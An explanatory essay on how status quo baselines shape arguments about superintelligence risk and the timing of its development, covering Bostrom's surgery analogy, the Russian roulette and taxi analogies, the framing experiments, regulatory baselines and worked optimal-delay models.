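# Status quo baselines in arguments about AI risk and the pace of AI development

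## What a baseline is and the two jobs it does

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), a baseline is the situation against which someone compares a proposed action, such as building a more powerful system or banning one. The most disputed action is the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who want to slow this work and many who want to speed it up agree that superintelligence might kill everyone. They disagree about what will happen if nobody builds it or somebody builds it later. Some assume the world will carry on much as it is. Others include in their baseline the daily deaths from disease and ageing, the danger of other new technologies, or the likelihood that a rival will build superintelligence anyway.

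Much of this disagreement is expressed through two analogies. Tam Hunt, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, among others, have likened AI development to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this comparison is misplaced. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead proposes the analogy of a patient with advanced heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous bypass operation.

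Russian roulette and the heart operation differ mainly in what happens to the person who declines, even if both carry the same risk of death. A revolver with one round in six chambers kills the player with a probability of about 17%, and we can assume the operation has the same risk. A player with forty years ahead of him keeps all forty if he puts the gun down, while pulling the trigger cuts his expected remaining life to about 33 years. In Bostrom's example, the heart patient who refuses surgery has several more months, which we can treat as a year. If a successful operation would give him twenty years, accepting the 17% risk raises his expected remaining life from one year to about 17. Roulette also offers no prize, which makes it an odd analogy for any technology. But adding a prize would not be enough to make the cases alike, since a healthy man would need a very large one before a one-in-six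 chance of death looked sensible.

Bostrom writes that the choice is not between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". If humanity forgoes superintelligence, he argues, 170,000 people will go on dying every day, and there will still be some existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), which looks set to grow. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's conclusion accelerationist but agrees that one should weigh the pros and cons of any action, so their disagreement is over what to count as a pro or a con.

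The word "baseline" can mean two different things. A no-action forecast is a prediction of what will happen if nobody takes the action. It can be true or false, and evidence can help show which. For example, a cardiologist who predicts that a patient will live several months without surgery may be wrong. A reference point is the state against which outcomes count as gains or losses. If the patient dies during the operation, he has lost several months compared with the forecast, and twenty years compared with the life a healthy man of his age could expect. Neither figure is a factual mistake. Choosing between them is partly a value judgement, so medical evidence alone can't settle it.

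### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the ranking alone

The choice of baseline doesn't change which option comes out best for anyone who ranks options by expected value. The heart patient, for example, could have a third option, which is to wait six months for a better surgeon. He has a one-in-four chance of dying from the disease while he waits, but the better surgeon cuts the risk of the operation to 10%. The figures are invented, and rounded to whole years.

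| Option | Expected years of life | Counted from the no-action forecast (1 year) | Counted from a healthy man's prospects (20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 17 | +16 | −3 |
| Operate in six months | 14 | +13 | −6 |
| Never operate | 1 | 0 | −19 |

The options have the same order and the same differences in value in both columns, even though one column contains no losses and the other contains only losses. If V(a) and V(b) are the expected values of two options and B is the value of the baseline, then V(a) − B is greater than V(b) − B exactly when V(a) is greater than V(b). This remains true if B is uncertain because it depends on how the world turns out, since the same expected value is subtracted from every row.

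A baseline can therefore change a verdict in only two ways. The first is through a wrong forecast, which misdescribes the option of not acting. If the entry for "never operate" is 20 instead of 1, as if the patient were healthy, refusing surgery becomes the best choice. Subtraction changes every row by the same amount, whereas a false forecast changes only the rows that depend on it, which are the last row and, to a lesser degree, the row in which the patient waits. Bostrom criticizes the roulette analogy for this kind of error.

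The other way a baseline can change the verdict is through the decision rule. Expected value counts a year below the reference point the same as a year above it, but many other rules do not. A regulator may require proof of safety only from whoever wants to change the status quo. Many people hold that a duty not to harm outranks a duty to help. Under rules like these, moving the reference point turns a gain into a loss, so the verdict can change even if no prediction does. Ranking projects by the ratio of benefits to costs has the same weakness, because a new reference point can turn a benefit into an avoided cost, which moves it from the numerator to the denominator.

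### One forecast, two reference points

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment that changed the reference point but not the forecast. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one that had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

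A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes reworded. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble, even though saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and all four programmes have the same expected death toll. Both groups were also given the same forecast of 600 deaths if nothing was done. The two wordings suggest different baselines, since lives saved are counted from a world in which all 600 people have died, and deaths from a world in which none have.

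Tversky and Kahneman explained that each additional life affects people less the further they are from the reference point, in either direction. A square root can stand in for that response. Counting lives saved, the certain option scores √200, about 14.1, and the gamble scores a third of √600, about 8.2, so the certain option wins. Counting deaths, the certain option scores −√400, or −20, and the gamble scores two-thirds of −√600, about −16.3, so the gamble wins. The preference reverses because the rule curves in opposite directions for gains and losses, and the change in wording moves the reference point that separates them.

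Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect in the same direction, at a little over half the original strength. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since the sentence leaves the fate of the other 400 open. In his experiments the effect disappeared once the text gave exact numbers. If he is right, the two groups were making different forecasts, and the classic demonstration of a shifting reference point is partly a result of ambiguous wording. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson tested the "exactly" wording in 2013 and still found a large effect. On balance the shift looks real, though anyone trying to demonstrate one should first check that both audiences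 expect the same future.

Nobody can defend the reversal in the disease problem, because the outcomes are identical. But a rule that treats losses differently from gains is not always an error. Most people think it worse to take someone's medicine than to fail to supply it, and that judgement needs a reference point. The launch of a superintelligence can be described either way. A failed launch takes eight billion lives if the baseline is the people now alive, while a successful launch saves most of those people if the baseline is the forecast that nearly all of them will be dead within a century anyway. People tend to use the present state as their baseline without noticing that they have chosen it, which psychologists call status quo bias.

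### How governments describe doing nothing

In Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells US federal agencies how to weigh the benefits and costs of a regulation. Agencies must measure both against a baseline, which the office defines as the best assessment of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". An agency may assume that the future will resemble the present only if that is a reasonable prediction.

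The economist Dale Whittington, who commented on a 2023 draft of the circular, would have preferred the term "dynamic baseline" for this reason. He points out that expecting nothing to change is also a forecast, and usually a poor one. In his example, a pollutant's emissions will rise without regulation, and a rule caps them at today's level. The cap achieves nothing compared with today, but it prevents the entire forecast rise, the size of which depends on whether one uses a high, medium or low projection.

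Whittington also thinks that one baseline is often too few. Analysts can get the result they want by choosing a forecast that makes the benefits look large or small, and showing several forecasts side by side exposes this. An average can mislead too. To learn how a flood defence affects different income groups, an analyst needs a forecast of the flood risk facing each group. He also observes that groups sometimes contest a baseline because they make different assumptions about property rights. A better forecast would not settle that kind of dispute, because it is about which reference point to use. Two farmers may agree on exactly how much water will flow down a river and still disagree about whose water it is, and so about which of them a dam would harm.

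The budget office issued a revised text of the circular on 9 November 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 original, which is now in force, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, regrets the loss of some of the revisions but considers the 2003 text still useful. The dispute was mostly about discount rates and how to weigh effects on rich and poor. Under both versions, the baseline is a forecast of the world without the rule.

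Environmental reviews have listed doing nothing as one of the options to compare, instead of using it as a number to subtract. Regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law that makes agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, long required every full impact statement to include a "no action" alternative. The Council on Environmental Quality (1981), the White House body that wrote those regulations, explained that the phrase had two meanings. For a continuing programme, such as managing a forest, it means carrying on with the present plan, and for a proposed project it means not going ahead with the project.

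The council added a qualification that matters a good deal for AI. If an agency's refusal would predictably lead other people to act, the analysis must include what they would do. In the council's example, an agency is deciding whether to permit a railway to an industrial site. If refusing would lead someone to build a road and send lorries down it, the no-action alternative includes the road and the lorries. An agency that describes that alternative as undisturbed countryside has made a false forecast.

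Those regulations no longer exist. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), published on 8 January, finalised an interim rule of February 2025 that deleted all of them, and the council has also withdrawn the 1981 guidance. The council had concluded that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies, according to the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*. Agencies now rely mainly on their own procedures. The Department of the Interior, for example, followed with a final rule and its own handbook. The no-action alternative survives in the statute. When Congress amended the Act in 2023, it required agencies to consider a reasonable range of alternatives and, where one of these is no action, to analyse the environmental harm of not going ahead. The surgery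 analogy raises the same question about the harm of declining.

### Risk over time, and a running example

Comparing acting now with acting later requires a way to describe danger that builds up over time. A hazard rate does this by giving the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up: at a constant 1% a year, the chance that the event has happened is about 40% after fifty years and 63% after a hundred. Background mortality, the rate at which people die of ordinary causes while they wait for a new technology, is a hazard rate.

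State risk is danger that accumulates with the time spent in a given condition. Transition risk is danger incurred once, by moving to a new condition, regardless of how long one waited beforehand. (Bostrom called it "step risk" in *Superintelligence*; the philosopher Toby Ord uses "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.) For the heart patient, the disease is a state risk and the operation is a transition risk. Russian roulette has only transition risk, so waiting a year before playing doesn't increase the danger.

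The choice of whose lives to count also affects the calculation, though it isn't a baseline in either sense. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, so extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of those now alive. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which makes a large difference to how much risk he can accept, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it states the surgery analogy flatly, when the conclusion depends on modelling assumptions that readers should see first. The complaint is partly fair, because someone can accept Bostrom's whole forecast and still refuse the surgery on behalf of people not yet born.

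To compare the baselines using one example, suppose that launching superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk because researchers use the time to make the system safer. The risk from launching after t years is then 20% × 0.9^t.

| Years of delay | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Reduction from waiting one more year (percentage points) |
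|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.8% | 0.1 |

Both starting figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured either. "Launch" means full deployment, treated as a single event. Bostrom makes the same simplification, though he grants that the real process may be gradual. The steady fall in risk is part of a forecast that depends on safety work continuing and nobody else launching during the delay. Each extra year of delay brings a smaller gain than the last, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what is lost by waiting. The example doesn't specify that loss. Each baseline assigns it a different value, and the first one discussed here sets it at zero.

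## The assumption that the world stays as it is

Stasis is the assumption that without advanced AI the world stays as it is, with no losses from waiting. It supports a short argument against building superintelligence:

1. We are safe as we are, and waiting costs us nothing.
2. Building superintelligence would add a risk of extinction.
3. Nobody may add a risk of extinction for the sake of a gain that people can do without.

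If all three premises are true, it would be wrong for anyone to build superintelligence. The first is a no-action forecast, and taken literally it is false, since people die every day. Bostrom accepts the second as readily as his opponents do. The third uses the present as a reference point, because "add" and "gain" are both measured from it. The third also depends on the first, since healthy people may be able to do without a gain that dying people can't.

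Few people would defend the first premise, that the world stays as it is, if asked about it directly. It tends to enter an argument unstated, through an analogy in which anyone who declines a gamble goes home unharmed. An argument that uses such an analogy may depend on the world staying as it is, or only on the losses from delay being small compared with the danger.

### What the roulette and taxi analogies assume

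Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, come closest to assuming that the world stays as it is. They argue that nobody can control a superintelligence, because control would require people to explain its choices, predict them and verify both the explanations and the predictions. They therefore compare building one to roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They recommend a pause and write that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence."

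The remark about hurry matters more to the argument than the number of rounds. Even if the operation were as risky as playing with five rounds in six chambers, Bostrom's heart patient would still live longer on average with it, since a one-in-six chance of twenty years is worth 3.3 expected years, compared with one year without it. A high risk rules out the gamble only if declining it leaves the player reasonably well off.

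Still, Hunt and Yampolskiy don't strictly need to assume that the world stays as it is. They also cite Toby Ord's view that we should consider humanity's entire likely future, which could last billions of years. Compared with that, a few decades of delay is a small loss, even if many people die in the meantime. Their larger problem is that a pause doesn't make us safer if control is impossible. Their premises support a permanent ban, and anyone who proposes one has to forecast the world's entire future without superintelligence.

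Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the same image with a different baseline. At a 2024 media event reported in *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, published by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, he called the status quo unacceptable, meaning companies playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that governments which allow this are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that competitors would overtake any who did so alone and investors would remove them. He expects the race to continue if governments do nothing, so his baseline is a world that keeps changing.

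In a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that companies should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as intelligent as people, unless they already know how to keep control of it. ITU's *AI Governance Day* records him comparing this requirement to the certificate an aircraft needs before it can be sold. People can support such a conditional delay while accepting that it has drawbacks, as long as they think the benefits are greater. That view becomes harder to defend the longer it takes to prove that AGI can be controlled.

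*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses a taxi ride in place of the revolver. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would obviously decline. By accepting, a passenger with forty years left to live would lose 0.4 years in expectation, or about 146 days, which is roughly 42,000 times the five minutes saved.

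Things do change in the story, but the delay does very little harm because the bridge will come down again and the passengers will arrive in the same health. Jumping carries a 1% risk of death for each of the four people, or 0.04 expected deaths. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, and waiting five minutes raised his chance of dying by more than about four percentage points, waiting would cause more expected deaths than jumping.

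Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He thinks three differences call for more restraint from Altman: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers. The second reason is doubtful, because the possible benefits grow along with the number of lives at risk. The benefit to each person exposed is what matters, and that might be small for a new chatbot but many years of life for a superintelligence that could cure ageing.

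His argument doesn't depend on the world staying as it is, either. He grants that the world is inherently dangerous, and says he would not object to a manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰. He argues that the present risk from AI is well into double-digit percentages and that developers should have to show it is small. In *Full speed ahead*, his later reply to Bostrom, he even calls the prospects for radical life extension excellent if an aligned superintelligence arrives. His objections there concern future generations, people's actual preferences, and their consent.

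The third premise can't be absolute because, as Häggström points out, even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, so there has to be a limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, every one would be within the limit, but together they would carry a 51% chance of extinction. People judge each new release against a present that includes the earlier releases that went well, so their baseline moves and they overlook the accumulated risk.

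### No best date for a launch

If G is the value of a successful launch and waiting has no downside, launching after t years in the running example is worth G × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^t). This value rises every year towards G without reaching it, so waiting another year is always better and there is no best launch date.

The risk reaches 1% when 0.9^t equals one-twentieth, which takes ln 20 ÷ −ln 0.9, or 28.4 years. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 22 years. After a century the risk is about five in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is still 42,500 expected deaths, and waiting one more year would avert about 4,250 of them. Someone who thought waiting had no downside would have no reason to refuse the extra year, then or later. But a person who accepts every extra year never launches and gets none of G. If a rule justifies each postponement but leads to an outcome that is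 bad by its own standard, it probably leaves out a downside of waiting.

Bostrom observes that the missing cost need not be death. Even if people stopped dying altogether, he argues, it could be best to launch eventually and without extreme delay. This requires that life would be better afterwards, that safety keeps improving, and that people discount the future, meaning they give less weight to good things the later they come. Delay then postpones the better life. Setting mortality to zero in his formula gives a target level of risk, at which one should stop waiting:

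p* = (1 − q₀/q₁) × ρ/(ρ + r)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after launch, ρ is the yearly discount rate, and r is the rate at which the risk declines (−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 in the running example). The resulting dates are as follows.

| Life after launch | Discount rate | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 3% | 5.6 years | 11% |
| Twice as good | 1% | 14.5 years | 4.3% |
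| A tenth better | 3% | 21.8 years | 2.0% |
| A tenth better | 1% | 30.7 years | 0.8% |
| Any improvement | 0% | No best date | – |

The first row describes people who would otherwise live for ever and who accept an 11% chance of extinction to improve their lives sooner. That looks reckless, but it is largely a result of the discount rate. At 3% a year, everything after the first century makes up only 5% of the value of an endless life. For readers who reject discounting, the last row applies again, but they then have to assume both that nobody dies and that nobody minds how late the benefits arrive. Those assumptions are much stronger than "we are safe for now".

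Real people might postpone forever even if they don't assume that the world will stay as it is. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water and thinks "not today" each time the chosen day arrives. Endless delay could also happen without weakness of will if the decision-makers were always fairly young and healthy. Waiting a few decades would be in their interest, and by then a new group with the same interests would have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

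### Whether favouring the present is a bias

People may readily assume that the world will stay as it is because they favour whatever already exists. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested this preference with a series of hypothetical choices. In one, subjects imagined inheriting a large sum and chose between investing in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other subjects read the same problem, except that a significant part of the money was already in one of the four investments, and the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. Subjects chose an investment much more often when the text described it as the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same tendency in records of university staff's real choices of health plans and retirement programmes.

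*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) also cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

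Preferring the status quo can be rational. Bostrom and Ord use the term "status quo bias" only for an irrational preference, where someone judges an option better because it preserves the status quo. People who refuse to swap a mug they have just received may have grown fond of it. Fondness is harder to use as an explanation for the inheritance experiment, because the bonds were imaginary. Neither experiment shows that any particular opponent of superintelligence is biased. Showing that requires a test that can be applied to an argument.

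### The reversal tests applied to the speed of AI

Bostrom and Ord devised two tests, originally for objections to raising human intelligence. The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, it is up to them to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, because very few values of a continuous parameter are local optima, meaning points from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

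To apply the test to the speed of AI development, we can ask people who reject faster AI whether they would also reject slower AI. Hunt, Yampolskiy, Russell and Häggström pass because they want it slower. Bostrom also passes when he favours an earlier launch. People who oppose both acceleration and a pause have to explain why the present speed is about right, which looks difficult if Russell is correct that competition sets it. No process has fitted the pace of AI to human welfare the way evolution may have fitted the size of the human heart to the body.

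The test is harder for opponents of superintelligence to pass if the parameter is how capable AI is. Someone who wants to freeze AI at today's level, but would not return to the AI of five years ago, seems to think that today's level is a local optimum. They could answer that a sharp rise in danger lies ahead, but that would justify stopping just short of the rise, and there is no particular reason to think AI is at that point today. A jump to superintelligence is about as large a change as anyone has proposed, and Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum.

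A participant in an online debate about delay suggested that speeding AI up by a year and adding 0.1 percentage points of existential risk might seem very different from slowing it down by a year and removing 0.1 points. Suppose a launch in 2040 carries a 5% risk and a launch in 2039 carries 5.1%. If 2040 is the plan, people may refuse to bring it forward, since that would add eight million expected deaths. If 2039 is the plan, the same people may refuse to put it back. The options are the same in both cases, so anyone who refuses both changes is favouring whichever date was already planned. In the running example, someone who consistently values a year at 0.1 points of risk should wait until another year removes only that much, which happens after about 28 years, when the risk reaches 1%.

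The double reversal test is for someone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad overall. It has two steps:

1. Imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the parameter in one direction, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to keep the parameter where it is.
2. If so, imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to vanish, and ask whether it would be good to reverse the intervention.

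If the answer to the second question is no, there is a strong prima facie case that the intervention would be good even without the natural factor. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord argue that the therapy would therefore have been a good idea even if the water had been clean.

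An equivalent for AI might be an earthquake that destroys half the world's advanced chip factories. Someone content with the present pace might want governments to build replacements. Once the old factories reopened, progress would run faster than it does now. If he would still keep the new ones open, he has a reason to build extra factories today. The test works equally well in the other direction, so it doesn't favour speed or caution. Suppose a discovery is about to double the pace, and governments adopt restrictions that bring it back to today's level. If he would keep the restrictions after the discovery's effect had worn off, he has a reason to adopt them now. Bostrom and Ord explain that the test contrasts two ideas of the status quo, the current value of a parameter and whatever results if nobody intervenes. People often use the first as a reference point, while the second is a no-action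 forecast.

### Good reasons for favouring the present

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, the philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs restating, that it is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors, Bostrom and Ord, thought, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof. He is also less confident than they are about the benefits of change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, who debate whether to become as intelligent as we are and can't foresee art or humour. Clarke agrees that greater intelligence would probably have helped the tribe live longer, but sees no good reason to think it would have made them happier.

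Bostrom and Ord accept some reasons for keeping the status quo, including the cost of the transition. The metric system is better than American units, yet switching might cost the United States more than it gained. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean changing clothes, buildings and vehicles. Bostrom and Ord add that transition costs are easy to exaggerate, because they occur only once while the benefits may be permanent. Häggström expects that even a successful superintelligence would disrupt every part of the labour market. A slower arrival would give people more time to adjust, though most of the disruption would still happen.

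Irreversibility is a stronger reason. If we wait a year we can still launch, but if a launch kills everyone we can't go back. Keeping a choice open has extra value, called option value, whenever we might learn something in the meantime. Bostrom's model of safety testing shows how large this value can be. He supposes that a new AI has one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. The AI fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One test before any further safety work would move the estimate to about 80% if the AI failed and 20% if it passed. A government that refused to launch at any risk above 30% could not launch without the test. The test would give it an even chance of being able to launch at 20%, even though testing doesn't make the AI any safer.

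This is a sounder argument for waiting than one that assumes the world stays as it is, because it doesn't require the wait to be harmless. It does require someone to learn something during the wait and act on it. Bostrom says that the value of testing depends crucially on whether those in charge let the results affect their decision. He also finds that tests sometimes bring the best launch date forward, since good results can arrive early. The argument also requires that launching later remain possible. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, especially under a strict global agreement that left nowhere for development to continue. The delay would then be as irreversible as the launch, and even a short pause is irreversible for anyone who dies during it.

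## The assumption that people go on dying

The 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, and a forecast that includes them counts lives lost in every year of delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He expects an aligned superintelligence, one that does what people want, to cure disease and reverse ageing. A decision about delay therefore has to weigh the people who die while we wait against the people a bad launch would kill.

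*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does this weighing on the person-affecting view. It leaves out what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. In the comments on the LessWrong version, Bostrom said he would not argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out separately because it may be one component of a more plausible view.

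### Launching now or never

The simplest model has two options, which are to launch today or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that rate permanently would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

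(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

By the same calculation, the heart patient gains from surgery at any risk below 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

The threshold depends only on how the two lives compare. If life after launch is better as well as longer, each year of it counts for more, and the tolerable risk rises. The second row of the table covers the case where ageing proves hard to treat and superintelligence adds only 20 years.

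| Life expectancy after launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Critics focused on the 97% risk figure. Bostrom answered that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable, since the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions. The figure is also a poor guide to action because it comes from comparing launching today with never launching. If the risk were 90% but falling every year, it would be far better to wait.

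### The best date

The second model lets the launch happen at any time t. Expected remaining years of life are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

Here m₀ is background mortality before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, mortality drops to m₁, or 1/1,400. The risk of a launch today is p₀, and r is the rate at which that risk declines, 0.105 in the running example.

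The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive on launch day by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to enjoy it. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the risk p* at which the two effects balance, and the time t* it takes to get there:

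p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*)

If the risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now. In the running example p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%, and the risk falls from 20% to that level in about eight months.

When the risk is 20%, another year of waiting gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. They lose 1,400 years by dying only if the launch would have worked, so the expected loss is 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400, or 28 years. The fall in risk adds 0.105 × 0.2 × 1,400, or about 29.5 years, and living through the year itself brings the gain to 30.5, so waiting is better. By the time the risk is 18%, the gain has shrunk to 27.6 years and the loss has grown to 28.7, so launching is better. Unlike someone who thinks waiting does no harm, a person who follows this rule eventually launches, because p* stays constant while the risk falls.

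| Initial risk | Background mortality | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/40 a year | 18.6% | 8.1 months |
| 20% | 1/80 a year | 10.0% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 1/40 a year | 18.6% | 9.4 years |

In Bostrom's model, a higher initial risk lengthens the best delay before launch but doesn't change the level of risk at which the delay should end. That level is lower when mortality is lower. The best delay is longest when safety work reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. With an initial risk of 20%, it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. The best delay is 2.6 years if the risk halves every year, but only nine and a half months if it falls by 99% a year, because the work is soon done.

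The eight-month figure is less precise than it looks. Launching today gives 1,120 expected years, launching after eight months gives 1,121, after five years 1,094, and after ten years 1,023. Waiting five years would therefore reduce life expectancy by about 2% and cut the chance of extinction from about 19% to 12%. Anyone who puts even a little weight on future generations would probably accept that tradeoff.

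The mortality figure has a larger problem. If 2.5% of eight billion people died each year, that would be 200 million deaths, about three times the real number. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but the wrong timing, because it makes a child as likely to die this year as a great-grandmother. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. The real death rate is about 0.8% a year. With that rate in the formula, p* drops to about 6% and the best delay in the running example becomes 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because today's population will age during the wait and die at a rising rate. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but this correction lengthens the best delay from months to around a decade.

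### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three assumptions about what people value. Each row below keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay in the running example |
|---|---|
| None (life-years only) | 8.1 months |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years |

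Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the gain from a successful launch. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life today and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so a successful launch is less than twice as good as no launch, compared with 35 times as good in the undiscounted model. Discounting can also shorten the delay if life after launch is much better than life now, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

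A better quality of life after launch shortens the justified delay only up to a point. With the same discount rate, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify launching immediately only when the risk is below 34%. Above 34%, the risk is falling faster than mortality and impatience reduce the expected value of that life, and the better that life would be, the more it matters to survive until it begins.

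Bostrom models risk aversion by assuming that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He takes the strength of this effect from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. The best delay is then 1.1 years, at which point the risk is still 17.9%. In the undiscounted choice between 40 years of life and 1,400, this risk aversion lowers the tolerable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

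### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, superintelligence could be launched today and safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in his multiphase model. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can finally study the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress then slows because the easiest problems are solved first.

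In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, so a risk that starts at 20% is 11.8% when AGI arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best plan is to pause for exactly those first 3.6 months, which lowers the risk to 8.2%. At the pre-AGI rate of 10% a year, the same proportional reduction would take more than three years.

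Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how soon AGI arrives. In this scenario the best plan is to skip the five-year wait for AGI, then pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes 3.7 years sooner, at a risk of about 10.5%. This reasoning underlies the paper's closing advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and be ready to slow down before deploying it. The case for haste rests on mortality, discounting and the better life expected after AGI, as in the simpler models, but putting the pause at the end is justified by the windfall, whose size Bostrom assumed for illustration.

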